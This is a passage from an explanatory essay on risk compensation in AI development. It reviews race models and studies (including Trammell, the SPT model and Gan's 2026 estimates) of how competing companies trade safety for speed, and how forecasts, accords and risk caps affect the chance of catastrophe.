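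Cappelen and colleagues make their largest concession on measures that limit damage. Handles fixed to the rock face would let the climber go higher, but they would also let her slow her fall, so she could be less badly hurt even when falling from a greater height. Cappelen and colleagues agree that adding them could be a great idea. For AI, the equivalent would be measures that limit the harm a system can do when it fails, and much of the case for them still holds despite the argument.

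### Companies in a race

The discussion so far has assumed a company with no rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of several companies competing to build a powerful AI system. Each company trades off performance against safety. A company that accepts a higher risk of disaster can expect a better system if no disaster happens, which gives it a better chance of beating the others.

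Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how a safety breakthrough can fail to reduce risk in this model. The breakthrough lets every company build equally capable systems at lower risk, but each company then uses some of the new safety to push performance further, because otherwise its rivals would overtake it. The extra risk can cancel the whole benefit. A safety improvement always reduces risk, however, for companies that already operate where extra performance is prohibitively expensive, the equivalent of Trammell's ceiling. Safety research may therefore do the most good among companies that care little about safety, while for more careful companies only a large improvement is sure to help.

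Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would raise total risk, because the improvement would have to work at all levels of performance and the race would have to follow a particular formula for who wins. Trammell gets an offset above 1 without any race, but he too assumes that safety work helps at every level. The disagreement about how bad compensation can get is therefore partly about whether safety techniques keep working on more capable systems. If they don't, and companies know it, the techniques give companies little reason to take more risk.

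Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the race between AI companies adds to the danger. In the model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research between the arrival of AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower company has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two thirds.

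| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One research share set for all, to maximise their joint payoff | 69 months | 4% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the table shows what follows from a very dangerous starting point and is not a prediction. When full speed carries a lower risk, the race explains a smaller gap. Below about 12 percent, the prize can't account for companies racing at the assumed speed.

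Companies hurry because each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and because arriving early improves its chance of commercial leadership. At racing speed, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. Without the prize of leadership, a company would accept that delay in return for less than a tenth of that reduction. Gan finds that the prize explains most of the difference in risk in the baseline, though the share depends on which of the two causes one removes first.

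The companies in this model know exactly how large the hazard is and race anyway, so a better forecast of the danger would not slow them, just as honest accuracy figures don't restrain an operator who already accepts the risk. Requiring every company to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research, instead of 5 percent, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

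Forecasts of a rival's progress might matter more than forecasts of the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. An accurate forecast could likewise make a company more reckless if it shows that the company is behind. But Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace, which suggests that openness can help.

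Governments could respond like the players who were behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival country as unacceptable.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance, and examines what happens when the price of computing power changes. In this model, subsidising the more safety-conscious competitors doesn't reliably make the outcome safer unless they are much more safety-conscious than the others.

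### How much companies are holding back

Trammell's worst results arise only if a company is holding back a great deal because of the danger. One reader replied that companies aren't doing this and perhaps never will. A company already releasing the most capable system it can has no room to respond to safety work by releasing a more capable one, so the work is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but expects restraint to matter more once companies can build systems that offer enormous benefits and pose large risks.

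The same reader argued that if companies do hold back, the main danger comes from whichever company sees the least risk, so anything that gives companies a shared understanding of the danger is valuable. The reader thinks much current safety research does this as well as making systems safer.

The model supports the point, but better forecasts can also lead pessimistic companies to take more risk. Suppose three companies can each cause a catastrophe, the true S is 2, and they estimate it at 0.5, 1 and 4.5, which average to the true value. The two pessimists choose C = 0 and the optimist chooses C = 3.5, so the chance of survival is 0.17. If all three learn the true value, each chooses C = 1 and the chance rises only to 0.22, because the two pessimists now release something risky too. If only the optimist learned it, the chance would rise to 0.61.

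A broader objection is that the same argument would apply to most other fields, where engineers improved safety without worrying about compensation and risk still fell. Stopping all AI safety work would also probably do little to slow AI companies, which suggests that their sense of the danger doesn't set their pace. People who still worry reply that AI is a special case because its builders understand it poorly. They argue that fixing the known problems could lower the perceived risk far more than the actual risk, and that a single failure might leave no chance to learn from it. This reply shows that compensation could be unusually harmful with AI, but it doesn't show that companies are restraining themselves now.

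A recent agreement fits the view that companies are showing little restraint. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from speed.

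Some companies may slow down voluntarily even if an accord doesn't address speed. But Gan notes that some in the industry object to proposals for restraint because a company that slows its capability research may lose its commercial lead to a rival.

A rule could hold companies back instead. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The chance of catastrophe in the scenario is about 40 percent under this rule, down from 75 percent. Risk compensation is most likely under a rule like this, because the companies are holding back and a risk estimate determines how far they can go. A better safety technique would let them speed up until the estimate reached the cap again, just as the warehouse operator stored more containers once sensors had made each one safer. An evaluation that understated the danger would also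 let them speed up, and the true risk would then exceed the cap. Even so, the companies in the scenario run a much higher risk without the rule.
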